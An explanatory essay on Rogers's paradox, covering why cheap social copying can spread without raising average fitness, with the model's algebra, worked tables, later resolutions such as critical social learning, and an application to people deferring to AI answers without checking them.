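# Rogers's Paradox and Deference to AI: How Much Independent Checking a Society Needs

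## The puzzle: why cheap copying might help nobody

Rogers's paradox is a result in the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how knowledge and behaviour pass between individuals through learning. The anthropologist Alan Rogers set it out in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He considered a population whose members can either find something out themselves, which takes effort, or copy someone else, which takes almost none. Rogers showed that, under simple assumptions, copying spreads because it is easier, and stops spreading when the average member does exactly as well as if nobody had ever copied. Since 2025, researchers have applied the result to people who get their answers from AI models.

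### Trying foods and copying elders

Rogers's example is diet. An animal that meets an unfamiliar food can eat some and wait. If it falls ill, it avoids that food; otherwise it adds the food to its diet. Rats are very good at this, and Rogers attributes their spread over much of the world to their willingness to experiment. But experimenting also means that they sometimes eat poison. A rat that copied an elder's diet would eat less poison, but it would miss any food the elder had never tried. The textbook chapter *Rogers’ Paradox* gives a human version, in which people eat what their neighbour eats unless the neighbour always looks sickly.

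Trying the food is individual learning, which means getting an answer directly from the world by trial, measurement or investigation. This can take time and energy, or expose the learner to poison or predators. Eating what the elder eats is social learning, which means taking an answer or a behaviour from someone else, usually with little time, energy or risk. The other person or animal doesn't have to be present. *Cognitive culture* (Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011), a review of research on when animals and people copy, also counts learning from another individual's products as social learning, so a cook who follows a written recipe is copying just as much as one who watches another cook.

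Copying has a weakness that appears only when the world changes. Suppose the shellfish in a bay were safe throughout an elder's life but became toxic the year after he died. His grandchildren still gather there because he did. They copied him perfectly, but their answer has gone stale, meaning that it was true when someone first found it out and has since become false. Anyone who tests the shellfish again will discover the change. If the elder was only copying his own elders, the last real test may have been several generations ago.

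How quickly answers become outdated depends on the subject. Rogers suggests that the foods available to foragers may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide to what to eat. He thinks this may be why a simple evolutionary model without copying correctly predicted which foods the Aché of eastern Paraguay pursued. Hunting techniques, by contrast, may be much easier to learn from others than by trial and error, and they should not become outdated quickly. One would therefore expect people to copy them, mostly with good results.

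### How a habit can spread without helping the average

Biologists measure a trait's success by its fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring that an individual with the trait leaves. Mean fitness is the population average, after subtracting any fitness lost through learning. Natural selection often raises mean fitness, but it doesn't have to, because it works on differences between individuals. A habit spreads if those who have it leave more offspring than those who lack it, whatever happens to the average. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that the balance between learning and imitating therefore depends on their relative fitness, not on the population's mean fitness.

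A habit can spread without helping the group if it benefits each user less as it becomes more common. Biologists call this a frequency-dependent payoff. The Stanford course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* mention left-handed fighters, who by one hypothesis have a small advantage as long as they are rare. The natural explanation is that their opponents have had little practice against them. If so, left-handedness should spread until opponents have had enough practice to erase the advantage. There would then be more left-handers, but the average fighter would win no more often than before, because every fight still has one winner and one loser.

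Copying has the same structure, although no rule of the game keeps the average fixed. An individual learner gains the same amount however many others are learning, because testing the same food carries the same risk and yields the same information. A copier does best when copiers are rare. Nearly everyone they could copy has then just tested the food, so they get an almost up-to-date answer without the risk. Boyd and colleagues liken this to cheating on a test, where you do as well as the pupil you copy from without studying. As copiers become more common, more of them copy other copiers. If everyone copies, nobody notices when the world changes, and the answer they share eventually becomes worthless.

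Between those extremes there is a mix at which copiers and learners do equally well, and copying stops spreading there. Learners in that mix do only as well as they did before anyone copied, so the copiers do no better than that either. The first copiers did benefit from avoiding poison and saving effort, but at this mix the harm from copying outdated answers cancels that benefit. Boyd and colleagues describe the copiers as free riders who multiply until they have destroyed the benefits of free riding. The exact mix depends on a few quantities that Rogers's equations relate to each other.

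Rendell and colleagues rightly remark that none of this is strictly paradoxical. Rogers himself wrote that the failure of selection to maximise mean fitness under frequency dependence was "hardly new", and cited work by geneticists going back to 1932. His new suggestion was that the evolution of culture was probably an example of it. This surprised people because it conflicted with something many of them believed.

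### The debate Rogers entered in 1988

The belief was part of a dispute over sociobiology, the programme of explaining social behaviour, including that of humans, by evolution. A 1975 book by the biologist Edward O. Wilson had started the dispute. Critics held that biology constrains culture so weakly that we can learn little from models of genetic evolution about why human behaviour varies. Sociobiologists replied with what Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had labelled the argument from natural origins. They reasoned that the human capacity for culture evolved, and that natural selection would have altered or destroyed it if the behaviour people learn from one another tended to reduce their fitness. Learned behaviour should therefore tend to enhance fitness, and a scientist can predict it reasonably well while ignoring how people pass it on.

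Both sides presented their premises as general truths about culture or evolution. Rogers saw that this made them easy to test, because a general truth must hold even in imaginary cases. He invented a species called the snerdwump, in which some members learn individually and the others copy the behaviour of one member of the previous generation, whom Rogers calls a cultural parent. Copying evolves among snerdwumps by natural selection, as the sociobiologists' argument requires, but it doesn't change their mean fitness. A capacity for culture can therefore evolve without being adaptive, if "adaptive" means that a population with the capacity does better than one without it.

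The argument depends on distinguishing adaptation from natural selection. Rogers uses "adaptation" for the observation that organisms suit their surroundings, and treats natural selection as one hypothesis about how they came to do so. Some evolutionists of the time defined adaptation as whatever selection produces. Under that definition, culture is adaptive simply because it evolved, so there is no need to investigate whether it is.

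Rogers's snerdwump model did not support the critics of sociobiology either. The behaviour that selection leaves in place can track the environment closely or hardly at all, depending on how efficient the two kinds of learning are, so biology sometimes constrains culture a good deal. Rogers regarded this as his main result. He conceded that few evolutionists still supported the crude claim that culture must be adaptive because it evolved. Later researchers nevertheless attached his name to the finding about mean fitness, and I suspect it has lasted because the intuition behind the crude claim is so hard to give up.

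Rogers did not claim that human culture is useless; he thought most social scientists would agree that it is adaptive, and the evidence strongly suggests that it is. Boyd and colleagues describe Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 with two ships and enough food for three years. The ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island, and everyone on the expedition died there. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for centuries. When Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903 and 1904, he learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

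So copying can be very valuable, but Rogers's result rules out one popular explanation of why. In that explanation, one person puts in the effort to discover something and everyone else then learns it with little effort. Boyd and colleagues found evolutionary psychologists still using this reasoning two decades later, and called it mistaken. If saving effort is the only advantage of copying, the population gains nothing in the long run. The gain must come from something snerdwumps lack, such as copiers who test what they have copied.

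### A source that is itself a copier

The question has returned because people can now copy from language models, which are programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of it, most of it written by people. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) describes such a model as learning socially from the entire population at once, since books and web pages record what people have found out. People then learn from the model. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, participants said they now consulted AI first, before Google, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow or the official documentation. Most also thought they learned less deeply this way than by reading, research, and trial and error.

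These two flows of information feed each other, and Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, explains why that could be a problem. Models that train on the output of earlier models lose knowledge from one generation to the next, rare knowledge first, and the remedies that work all bring in information from outside the loop. Much of that information has to come from people who write down what they have found out, but those people can now ask a model instead. A programmer who tracks down a fault may post the solution, but has nothing new to post if the solution came from a model. Software, prices and laws keep changing, so if too few people find things out for themselves, the models' answers become outdated. Asking a model then becomes less useful as more people do it, which is the snerdwumps' predicament. The parallel is imperfect, since some AI systems can also test things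 for themselves, for instance by running code.

Deference to AI, in what follows from this, means acting on an AI model's answer without testing it.

Le sorts people by how they get an answer to a question. A learner works out the answer alone. An asker defers to the AI by accepting its answer without testing it. A checker asks the AI, tests its answer against the world, and works out the answer alone if the AI is wrong. One person can be all three in a day, for example by asking for a recipe and later checking the dose of a medicine.

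Payoff replaces fitness here, because people seldom die of a wrong answer from a language model. They also change their habits within a lifetime, by noticing what works, whereas snerdwumps change only because some leave more offspring than others. Payoff is the value of a right answer to the person who gets one, minus the time, effort or money spent getting it. Mean payoff, the average over everybody, replaces mean fitness. The model is measured by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right when someone uses them.

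Three more quantities turn the worry into a calculation. The rate of change, u, is the chance that a true answer becomes false within one period, which for Le is the time from one model release to the next. Finding out for oneself uses up a fraction c of the value of a right answer, and h is the share of people who do so. Le works through a case where u is 0.05, so one true answer in twenty becomes false each period, and c is 0.3, so finding out uses up 30% of the value of a right answer.

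Given u and c, how large must h be, or how many people must check, for AI answers to stay reliable? And will that many people keep checking when each could save the effort by asking the AI? The snerdwumps give some reason to doubt it. Each did what was best for itself, and the population ended up with just enough individual learning to make copying no better than learning individually.

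## Rogers's model: how copying spreads without raising average fitness

The amount of individual learning that persists among the snerdwumps in Rogers's model depends on how much fitness an individual gives up to find something out and how often the world changes. Rogers derived this relation in a few lines of algebra, which also show why average fitness ends up where it was before copying spread.

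### Two environments and two behaviours

The environment is in one of two states, 0 or 1, and every snerdwump adopts one of two behaviours, also called 0 and 1. A behaviour that matches the environment gives a fitness of w + b, and one that doesn't gives w - b. For example, if the shellfish in a bay are either safe or toxic, the two behaviours are eating them and leaving them alone. In the model, eating toxic shellfish and leaving safe ones alone are equally bad mistakes. A snerdwump that guesses is right half the time, so its average fitness is w.

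The environment has a probability u of being disturbed in each generation. After a disturbance, its two possible states are equally likely, whatever the state was before. An answer from before the last disturbance is therefore no better than a guess. Half of all disturbances leave the state unchanged, so the chance that it changes in a given generation is u/2.

An individual learner always discovers the current state, and the effort uses up a fraction c of the benefit b. Its fitness is

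w + b(1 - c).

The share of the population that copies, which Rogers calls p, does not appear in this formula, and the whole result depends on that.

### What a copier can expect

A copier adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. With probability 1 - p, that member was a learner, and the behaviour is one generation old. Otherwise, that member was also a copier, and the behaviour is older. The chance that it is exactly two generations old is p(1 - p), because the copier must have picked another copier who had picked a learner. For three generations, the chance is p²(1 - p), and so on.

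A copied answer is worth b if nothing has disturbed the environment since somebody found it out, and nothing extra otherwise. The chance of no disturbance is 1 - u over one generation, (1 - u)² over two and (1 - u)³ over three. Multiplying each age's probability by the chance that an answer of that age is still good, and adding up, gives the copier's expected benefit:

b × [(1 - p)(1 - u) + p(1 - p)(1 - u)² + p²(1 - p)(1 - u)³ + …]

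Each term is the previous one multiplied by p(1 - u). The terms form a geometric series, whose sum is the first term divided by one minus that multiplier. The copier's fitness is therefore

w + b(1 - p)(1 - u) / (1 - p(1 - u)).

Rogers's own version also multiplies the benefit by 1 - s, where s is the fraction of the benefit lost by copying. We can drop s by setting it to zero, which is close enough to the truth in most cases of interest. Rogers reports that subtracting a loss for copying, instead of multiplying by 1 - s, would not change his qualitative conclusions either.

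The formula gives sensible results at both extremes. When copiers are extremely rare, p is close to 0 and a copier's fitness is close to w + b(1 - u), because the copier gets the answer without having to learn it individually, with only a small risk that the world has changed since the last generation. When everyone copies, p is 1 and a copier's fitness falls to w, the fitness of someone who guesses.

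Copying stops spreading where the two fitnesses are equal. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the equilibrium share of copiers:

p = (c - u) / (c(1 - u)).

The remaining members are learners, and their share is h = u(1 - c) / (c(1 - u)). Copying can start to spread only if c is larger than u, because the first copier saves c but takes a risk of u that the copied answer is out of date.

At this point, copiers and learners both have a fitness of w + b(1 - c), so the population's mean fitness is the same as if nobody copied.

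### From the first copier to the equilibrium

Rogers plotted the fitness of learners and copiers, and the population average, for w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. These values are extreme, since learning uses up nine tenths of its benefit and the environment changes in four generations out of five. Learners' fitness stays at 1.1 however many copiers there are. Copiers' fitness falls from 1.2 when they are rare to 1.0 when everybody copies, and it equals the learners' at about 56% copiers. The population average starts at 1.1, rises to just under 1.12, returns to 1.1 where the two fitnesses are equal, and would fall to 1.0 if copying kept spreading.

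Le's values, u = 0.05 and c = 0.3, describe a calmer world. Here u is again the chance that a true answer becomes false, and a right answer counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Rogers's equations then apply unchanged with w = 0 and b = 1, because they only require an expired answer to be worth w on average. A learner's payoff is 0.70. The other payoffs depend on how many people copy:

| Share who copy | Average age of a copied answer (periods) | Copier's payoff | Average payoff of everyone |
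|---|---|---|---|
| The first copier | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 88% (equilibrium) | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The first copier is slightly less accurate than the learners but avoids all the effort of learning, and so gets a payoff of 0.95 compared with their 0.70. As others begin to copy, the population benefits at first. When half the people copy, the average copied answer is still only two periods old, and the average payoff has risen to 0.80. If copying stopped there, culture would be adaptive in Rogers's sense.

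Copying spreads past 60% because a learner who starts copying at that point still gains 0.18. The switch also leaves one fewer person finding things out, so everyone who copies now draws on slightly older answers. Almost all of that loss falls on the other copiers, and none falls on the remaining learners. Past roughly 60%, these losses outweigh the switchers' gains and average fitness declines, but copying remains the better choice for each person until about 88% copy. Average fitness would therefore be highest with about 40% learners, but only about 12% remain.

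The course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* point out that this equilibrium is stable. Copiers do better than learners when their share of the population is below the equilibrium level and worse when it is above, so their share moves back toward that level.

Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, liken a group's knowledge to a public good, which benefits nearly everyone regardless of who provides it. Free riding does little harm where knowledge stays true. One death from eating a mushroom centuries ago may be enough to teach a tribe to avoid it permanently. When the environment keeps changing, someone has to keep gathering new information, and each person would rather someone else did it.

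Copying makes the population less accurate even though the average payoff stays the same. Before anyone copied, everybody in the running example was right, and learning reduced each person's payoff by 0.3. At the equilibrium the learners are still always right, but the copiers are right only 70% of the time, so about 74% of the population is right. Only one person in eight still learns, so the average reduction from learning falls from 0.3 to about 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from 0.74 gives 0.70, the same average payoff as before, because the saved effort exactly offsets the lost accuracy. Anyone who cares about accuracy for its own sake, or about mistakes that harm third parties, should still count the lower accuracy as a loss, although it doesn't show up in the mean payoff.

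Copiers' 70% accuracy equals 1 - c and doesn't depend on the rate of change, u, because copying spreads until the unreliability of copied answers cancels the effort saved. If u fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the share of learners would drop from 12% to a little over 2%, and copiers would still be wrong 30% of the time.

### Averages over time

Rogers's formulas give averages over many generations, and any one generation can look quite different from them. The tutorial chapter *Model 18* simulates a version of the model with 10,000 individuals over 1,000 generations. All start as learners, and mutation occasionally turns a learner into a copier or the reverse. In this version, learners find the correct behaviour only half the time, at a cost of 0.2 against a benefit of 1. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability 0.9, and when it changes, every behaviour from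 the previous generation becomes incorrect.

Copiers soon became the majority. Their share fluctuated around 0.8, close to the 0.83 that the algebra predicts, and mean fitness fluctuated around the level of a population of learners only. After the environment changed, all the copiers were wrong at once and learners gained ground. While the environment was stable, correct behaviour spread again and copying was the better strategy. Halving the fitness penalty for learning to 0.1 reduced the share of copiers to roughly half, as the equation predicts. Without environmental change, copiers took over almost completely and mean fitness rose clearly above the learners' level. Rogers's result therefore holds even when learners are imperfect, but only if the environment changes.

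Rogers also assumed that the mix of copiers and learners changes much more slowly than the behaviour people copy. This is reasonable for genes, and it means that the stock of answers reaches its long-run quality for any given share of copiers before that share changes. Human habits can change much faster, and copying can then look better than it is. Suppose everyone in the running example stopped learning for themselves at the same moment, when all existing answers were fresh. Copiers would be right 95% of the time in the first period, 90% in the second and about 74% in the sixth, which still beats the learner's payoff of 0.70. Copying would become slightly worse than learning only in the seventh period. Until then, no individual would gain by returning to learning, even though nobody was updating the answers.

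### How closely behaviour fits the environment

Rogers wanted to know how well a scientist could predict behaviour while ignoring copying. A model without culture predicts that everybody does what suits the current environment. He measured the agreement with this prediction by r, the correlation between the behaviour of a randomly chosen snerdwump and the state of the environment. If everyone always behaves appropriately, r is 1. If behaviour bears no relation to the environment, r is 0. Where copying has evolved and costs nothing, he found that

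r = (1 - c) / (1 - u).

Rogers interprets the numerator as the efficiency of individual learning, meaning the fraction of the possible benefit that a learner keeps after subtracting what learning takes away. The denominator is the efficiency of copying. A copier loses a fraction u of the benefit to change, even when copying directly from a learner. In his figure r is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. In the running example it is 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74, the same as the share of people with a right answer. A model that ignores culture explains a fraction r² of the variance in behaviour, which is a little over half in the running example.

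The formula implies, oddly, that behaviour at equilibrium fits the environment better when the environment changes faster. If u rises from 0.05 to 0.2 while c stays at 0.3, r rises from 0.74 to 0.875. Copied answers go out of date sooner, which makes copying less attractive, so the share of learners grows from 12% to 58%. Making it easier to find things out also raises r. With c at 0.15 instead of 0.3, and u back at 0.05, about 30% of people are learners and r is 0.89. Easier copying lowers r, so in this model a technology that only makes it easier to obtain other people's answers should leave fewer people with right ones.

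Rogers examined whether a population could copy nearly everything and still behave appropriately. He considered a case where copiers make up 90% of the population and r is also 0.9. Under his equations, the environment must then change only once every 162 generations on average. He put that at nearly 4,700 years for humans, which implies generations of about 29 years. He thought that in an environment that stable, inborn behaviour may outcompete learning of any kind. He concluded that we should not expect behaviour to match the environment closely where most learning is social.

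The figure of 162 generations depends heavily on the thresholds chosen. With thresholds of 80% copiers and an r of 0.8, the same equation gives 32 generations, or a little over 900 years. Prices and software change faster than that, but plenty of useful knowledge about tides, timber and the habits of animals must have stayed true for longer. Rogers asked readers to treat the numerical side of the model with some scepticism. He defended it by comparison with the Hardy-Weinberg theorem, a basic result of population genetics that usually makes roughly correct predictions even though its premises almost never hold. His conclusion about mean fitness needs less defending, because a counterexample to a general claim only has to be consistent.

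### What Rogers left out

Having shown that culture need not be adaptive, Rogers had to say why human culture apparently is. He named four things missing from his model that might account for it:

- Successful individuals are no more likely than others to have their behaviour copied. A snerdwump is as ready to copy a sickly elder as a healthy one.
- Copiers have no preference for behaviours that work. Shown two ways of preparing the same root, they don't favour the one that removes the poison.
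- Nobody improves on what they have copied. The value of an answer can only decay as it passes from one generation to the next, whereas a human toolmaker can copy a harpoon and then make a better one.
- Nobody chooses between copying and finding out according to how good the available information is. A snerdwump born a copier goes on copying even when the answer in front of it is obviously out of date.

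Rogers said that any of these might help make culture adaptive, and that their relative importance was unclear. He also noted that the model assumes the payoff of each behaviour does not depend on how many others adopt it. This may be true of farming or foraging techniques, but rarely of social behaviour such as bargaining or fighting, so he considered the model a poor guide to social behaviour.

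Other details of the model matter much less. Rogers pointed out that if copiers do not choose whom to copy at random, only the shape of their fitness curve changes. As long as the curve starts above the learners' line and falls steadily until it is below it, the two must cross, and at the crossing everyone has the learners' fitness. It also makes little difference whether one gene or many incline an individual to copy, provided that selection favours whichever way of learning has the higher fitness.

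Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined the result in detail in 1995. According to Kameda and Nakanishi, they concluded that it is logically correct as long as the only benefit of copying is that copiers avoid the effort of learning. This condition matters because learners and copiers do equally well in any stable mix, so average fitness can rise above its level before copying appeared only if learners do better than they did then. Copying that only saves copiers effort doesn't help learners. To raise the average, copying must make learning easier or more accurate, or individuals who both copy and learn must replace pure learners. Critical social learners, for example, copy first and learn for themselves only if the copy fails.

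The argument also assumes that copiers draw on the whole population. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated individuals who copy their neighbours and whose offspring settle nearby. They found that copying could then leave average fitness either above or below the learners' level. The exact equality in Rogers's model therefore depends on a well-mixed population.

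### Why "paradox" is a loose word for this

Rogers's result conflicts with the belief that culture enhances fitness, but that belief is not part of his model. The result is therefore not a paradox in the strict sense, which requires a contradiction derived from premises that all seem true. Rendell and colleagues trace the name to the conflict with that outside belief. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* goes further and presents the finding as a challenge to the idea that social learning improves group-level fitness, which is too strong a claim given how much Rogers left out.

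Biologists who study feeding had long known a similar pattern. In a flock of birds, some individuals, called producers, search for food, and others, called scroungers, follow them and eat what they find. Nobody is surprised that scrounging does nothing for the average bird, but *Model 18* remarks that people didn't see the same thing in social learning until Rogers's model. The delay may have arisen because a copied answer, unlike eaten food, stays with the person who found it. People therefore naturally expect copying to leave the group with more, which it does up to a point.

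## Critical learners and other rules that make copying pay

Rogers's snerdwumps are born either learners or copiers and never switch. An individual that can do both could copy first and learn only when copying fails. Several proposed solutions to the paradox start from this idea. Others keep the separate types and change what copiers do with an answer, whom they copy, or how quickly the mix of types adjusts.

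### Copying first and testing the copy

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) extends Rogers's model so that individual learning can fail and copying can be inaccurate. It also adds the critical social learner, who copies a behavior first, tests it, and learns individually only if it fails. In the bay with the toxic shellfish, a critical social learner would gather where his grandfather did, eat a small piece, and look for other food if it made him ill.

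Such a learner ends up wrong only if both attempts fail. If copying succeeds with probability p_s and finding out succeeds with probability p_i, the chance of ending up right is

1 - (1 - p_s)(1 - p_i).

The more people are right in one generation, the larger p_s is in the next. Suppose everyone is a critical social learner and finding out for oneself succeeds with probability z = 0.66, and ignore costs and any effect on survival. Just after the world changes, copying always fails, so everyone tries for themselves and 66% end up right. In the next generation, 66% copy a right answer and the rest try for themselves, which brings the share who are right to 88%. It reaches 96% one generation later and keeps rising until the world changes again.

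For the long-run average, call the share of people who are right x. A copy is good with probability (1 - u)x, and those whose copy fails find the answer with probability z. So x = (1 - u)x + (1 - (1 - u)x)z, which gives

x = z / (1 - (1 - u)(1 - z)).

With z = 0.66, about 99.5% of people are right when u is 0.01, and 80% are right even when u is 0.5. People who learned only on their own would be right 66% of the time in either case. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, had already derived an equivalent formula for individuals who copy first and learn alone if copying fails. Enquist and colleagues later named this kind of learner.

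In the running example, where u is 0.05, c is 0.3 and finding out always succeeds, a population of critical social learners is always right. If copying and testing don't reduce the payoff, each person needs to find out only when the copied answer is out of date, which happens one time in twenty. The average payoff is 1 - 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.985, compared with 0.70 for learners alone and for Rogers's mix.

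On average, 5% of people in this population find out the answer for themselves in a given period, compared with 12% in Rogers's mix, yet everyone is right instead of 74%. Critical social learners do this only when an answer has failed, while Rogers's learners mostly rediscover answers that are still true.

Enquist and colleagues found that a population of critical social learners resists invasion by other types unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than finding out. The success rate of finding out hardly matters, because successes accumulate. By the formula, if people could find the answer only one time in ten and u were 0.01, 92% of them would still be right.

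### Finding out first and copying only after failure

The conditional social learner uses the two methods in the opposite order. If people can always recognise a wrong answer, both rules are equally likely to succeed, since each fails only when copying and finding out for oneself both fail. The rules differ in how much effort they take.

A critical social learner always pays for copying, and saves the cost of finding out, c, whenever the copy is good. A conditional social learner always pays for finding out, and saves the cost of copying, c_s, whenever finding out succeeds. Critical social learning is therefore cheaper when

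c × p_s > c_s × p_i.

Copying usually takes much less effort than finding out for oneself, so this condition is easy to satisfy. With c at 0.3, c_s at 0.05 and p_i at 0.66, copies need to be right only 11% of the time.

Rendell and colleagues derived a version of this condition with an extra term for near misses. In their simulations, a critical social learner who rejects a copied behaviour and then fails to find the answer is left with a random behaviour, even if the rejected one was better. A conditional social learner tries to find the answer before copying, so one who fails at both is left with somebody else's behaviour, which may be almost right. This favours conditional social learning if near misses bring large benefits.

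Differences between places can also favour conditional social learning. When conditions varied from place to place in the simulations, copied answers were more often wrong, so critical social learners more often had to use both methods. Conditional social learning then won in a much wider range of cases. Critical social learning typically took over once finding out for oneself cost about ten times as much as copying.

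Rendell and colleagues also found cases where individuals who copied at random and tested nothing did better than those following either rule. This happened when there were few possible behaviours, and learning without copying took a lot of effort and was unreliable. Almost any copied behaviour was then good enough. They suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as possible examples, since a beginner may struggle to invent a pleasing pattern but can choose from many that people already like.

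### Why copying has to help the learner

According to Section 2, copying raises average fitness only if it makes learning itself easier or more accurate. In 1995, Boyd and Richerson tested whether the paradox held under several alternative assumptions. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* reports that it held under other patterns of environmental change, and also when copiers could recognise who was a learner. Average fitness rose only once individuals could combine copying with learning for themselves.

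Boyd and Richerson's 1996 model separates the two possible gains. Let D be the value of a skill, which an individual can work out alone with probability z. Someone who copies it successfully gains, compared with someone who learns alone,

D(1 - z) + (cost of finding out - cost of copying).

The first term is the gain in accuracy, because learning alone would have failed with probability 1 - z. The second is the effort saved. Boyd and Richerson weigh these gains against a fixed penalty for having the capacity to copy, such as the mental machinery needed for imitation.

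The accuracy term can be large even if copying saves no effort. Suppose that individuals learn the skill on their own one time in ten, the environment changes once in a hundred generations, and an imitator observes one other individual. When imitators are rare, the people they observe seldom have the skill, so the capacity to imitate is worth only 9% of the skill's value. When everyone imitates, the skill has had time to spread, and the capacity is worth 82%. A capacity with a fixed disadvantage equal to, say, 30% of the skill's value could therefore persist once it was common but could not spread from a few individuals.

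Boyd and Richerson think this may explain why simple traditions are common among animals while cultures that accumulate improvements are rare. The capacity for such a culture may first have evolved for another reason, such as predicting what other group members will do.

### Improving a copied skill

Rogers had suggested that culture might become adaptive if people improved on what they copied. Boyd and Richerson's second model shows how strong this effect can be. Each individual moves their starting behaviour some fraction of the way towards the best one for the current environment. If that fraction is a tenth, somebody who starts from scratch closes 10% of the gap in a lifetime. If each generation starts where the last one finished, ten generations close 65% of the gap and twenty close 88%. The population spends most of its time near the best behaviour as long as its behaviour improves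 faster than the environment changes.

This requires learners to copy the behaviour itself. A young monkey that follows its mother may come to eat the same foods, but only because she leads it to places where it discovers them for itself. Boyd and Richerson imagine early humans learning to make stone flakes in the same way, by spending time near others working with suitable stones. If one talented individual found a way to make better flakes, the improvement would be lost when that person died, because everyone else would still be working out how to make flakes from the beginning.

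Rogers's paradox remains even when skills can be improved, if copiers never improve what they copy. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, modelled skills with an unlimited number of levels, each building on the one below. For example, a person can use a rock as an axe, then sharpen it, drill a hole in it and fit a handle. Learners work their way up until they fail at some step. Pure copiers can reach at most the level of the person they copy, and copying errors take them lower. In their model, copiers' fitness fell below the learners' as copiers became more common.

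A critical social learner in this world needs a standard for what counts as good enough. Ehn and Laland first assumed that every level adds the same benefit. Stopping at a fixed standard then never makes sense, and selection favours the "individual refiner", who copies first and always tries to improve the result. Refiners accumulated more learned behaviour than any other type they compared.

They then assumed that each further level adds less than the one before, which they consider more realistic. Critical social learning usually won then too, but it raised average fitness only if the standard was high enough. When people were satisfied with a single level, which in the axe example means a plain rock, the paradox returned. Most copied something that met the standard and stopped there, so few discovered anything better.

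In one of their examples, each person did best by accepting a skill at level three, but the group would have done best if everyone had held out for level six. Someone who keeps working past level three does all the extra work, while much of the benefit goes to those who copy the result. So critical social learning can raise the average and still leave people learning too little for themselves, for the same reason as in Rogers's model.

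### Copying neighbours

Rendell and colleagues simulated local copying on a grid of 6,400 individuals, each with eight neighbours. Under many conditions, copiers took over almost completely, and average fitness fell below that of a population of learners.

The cause was at the borders between copiers and learners. A copier next to a learner gets fresh answers without the effort of learning and does better than the learner, so copiers advance along the border. Copiers further inside their territory do badly because they can only copy each other's outdated answers. But their offspring settle nearby, so they never compete with the learners and their low fitness does not slow the advance. If a mutation produces a learner among them, the surrounding copiers benefit from its discoveries without the effort of making them and soon displace it.

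When Rendell and colleagues made survival depend on fitness as well, populations shrank, and some died out. If individuals copied their neighbours but their offspring could settle anywhere, the results matched those for a fully mixed population, so local copying alone was not enough to cause the declines.

In some of the same simulations, copying raised average fitness above the learners' level. In a uniform environment, this happened only when there were few possible behaviours, learning for oneself greatly reduced fitness, and offspring started with their parent's behaviour. Parents whose behaviour worked had more offspring, so a larger share of the behaviour available to copy was correct. When Rendell and colleagues gave newborns a random behaviour instead, the benefit disappeared.

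### Copying those who have survived

Survival can similarly improve the available answers. Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *When Does Selection Favor Learning from the Old?*, gave Rogers's model overlapping generations. The young learn once and keep that behaviour for life, even if it becomes outdated. With this change alone, the paradox remained, and average fitness still equalled that of a population of individual learners.

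The results were different when the right behaviour helped adults to survive. People with the wrong behaviour then died younger, so older adults were more likely to have the right one. In an example where individual learning succeeded half the time, copiers made up 98% of the population on average. After each environmental change, the share of people with the right behaviour rose until nearly everyone had it. When the right behaviour instead increased the number of offspring, only 38% of people were copiers, and the share with the right behaviour rose no higher than learners could achieve alone.

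This comparison is about accuracy, because Deffner and McElreath chose parameters that gave all the populations about the same growth rate. The sorting that produces the accuracy has a drawback, because it works through the deaths of people who were wrong. With so few learners left, the population also took a relatively long time to recover after the environment changed.

It is not always better to copy the old. In a population of roughly constant size, older people are more often right than younger ones if the share of the young who learn the right behaviour is below

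1 - u / (1 - σ),

where σ is the survival rate of people with wrong answers divided by that of people with right ones. If a wrong answer reduces survival by a tenth and u is 0.01, the old are better informed as long as fewer than 90% of the young get the answer right. With u at 0.05 the limit is 50%. At 0.1 it is zero, because answers go stale as fast as deaths remove the wrong ones.

### Which models keep the paradox

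Aoki and Feldman (2014) review the theory since 1985 in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* and trace the paradox partly to Rogers's assumption that the mix of learners and copiers changes slowly. They conclude that the paradox is built into the method based on this assumption when each individual uses only one kind of learning, and that other methods often remove it. They do not find it in models where individuals mix both kinds of learning or use them at different stages of life. *Model 18* suggests that humans do the latter, since children imitate almost compulsively while adolescents and adults experiment more.

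Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, had tested the assumption about speed. They simulated learners and copiers for 200,000 generations and let fitness change the proportion of each in every generation. As in the simulation in *Model 18*, learners became more common after each environmental change and then declined. The population therefore did more learning when it was needed, although no individual switched between learning and copying.

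Average fitness rose above the learners' level in many of these simulations, by as much as 120%. The increase was largest when the environment was fairly stable, the benefit of a right answer was large compared with baseline fitness, and finding it reduced fitness by an intermediate amount. Rogers's result remained a good approximation when the benefit was small or the environment changed often.

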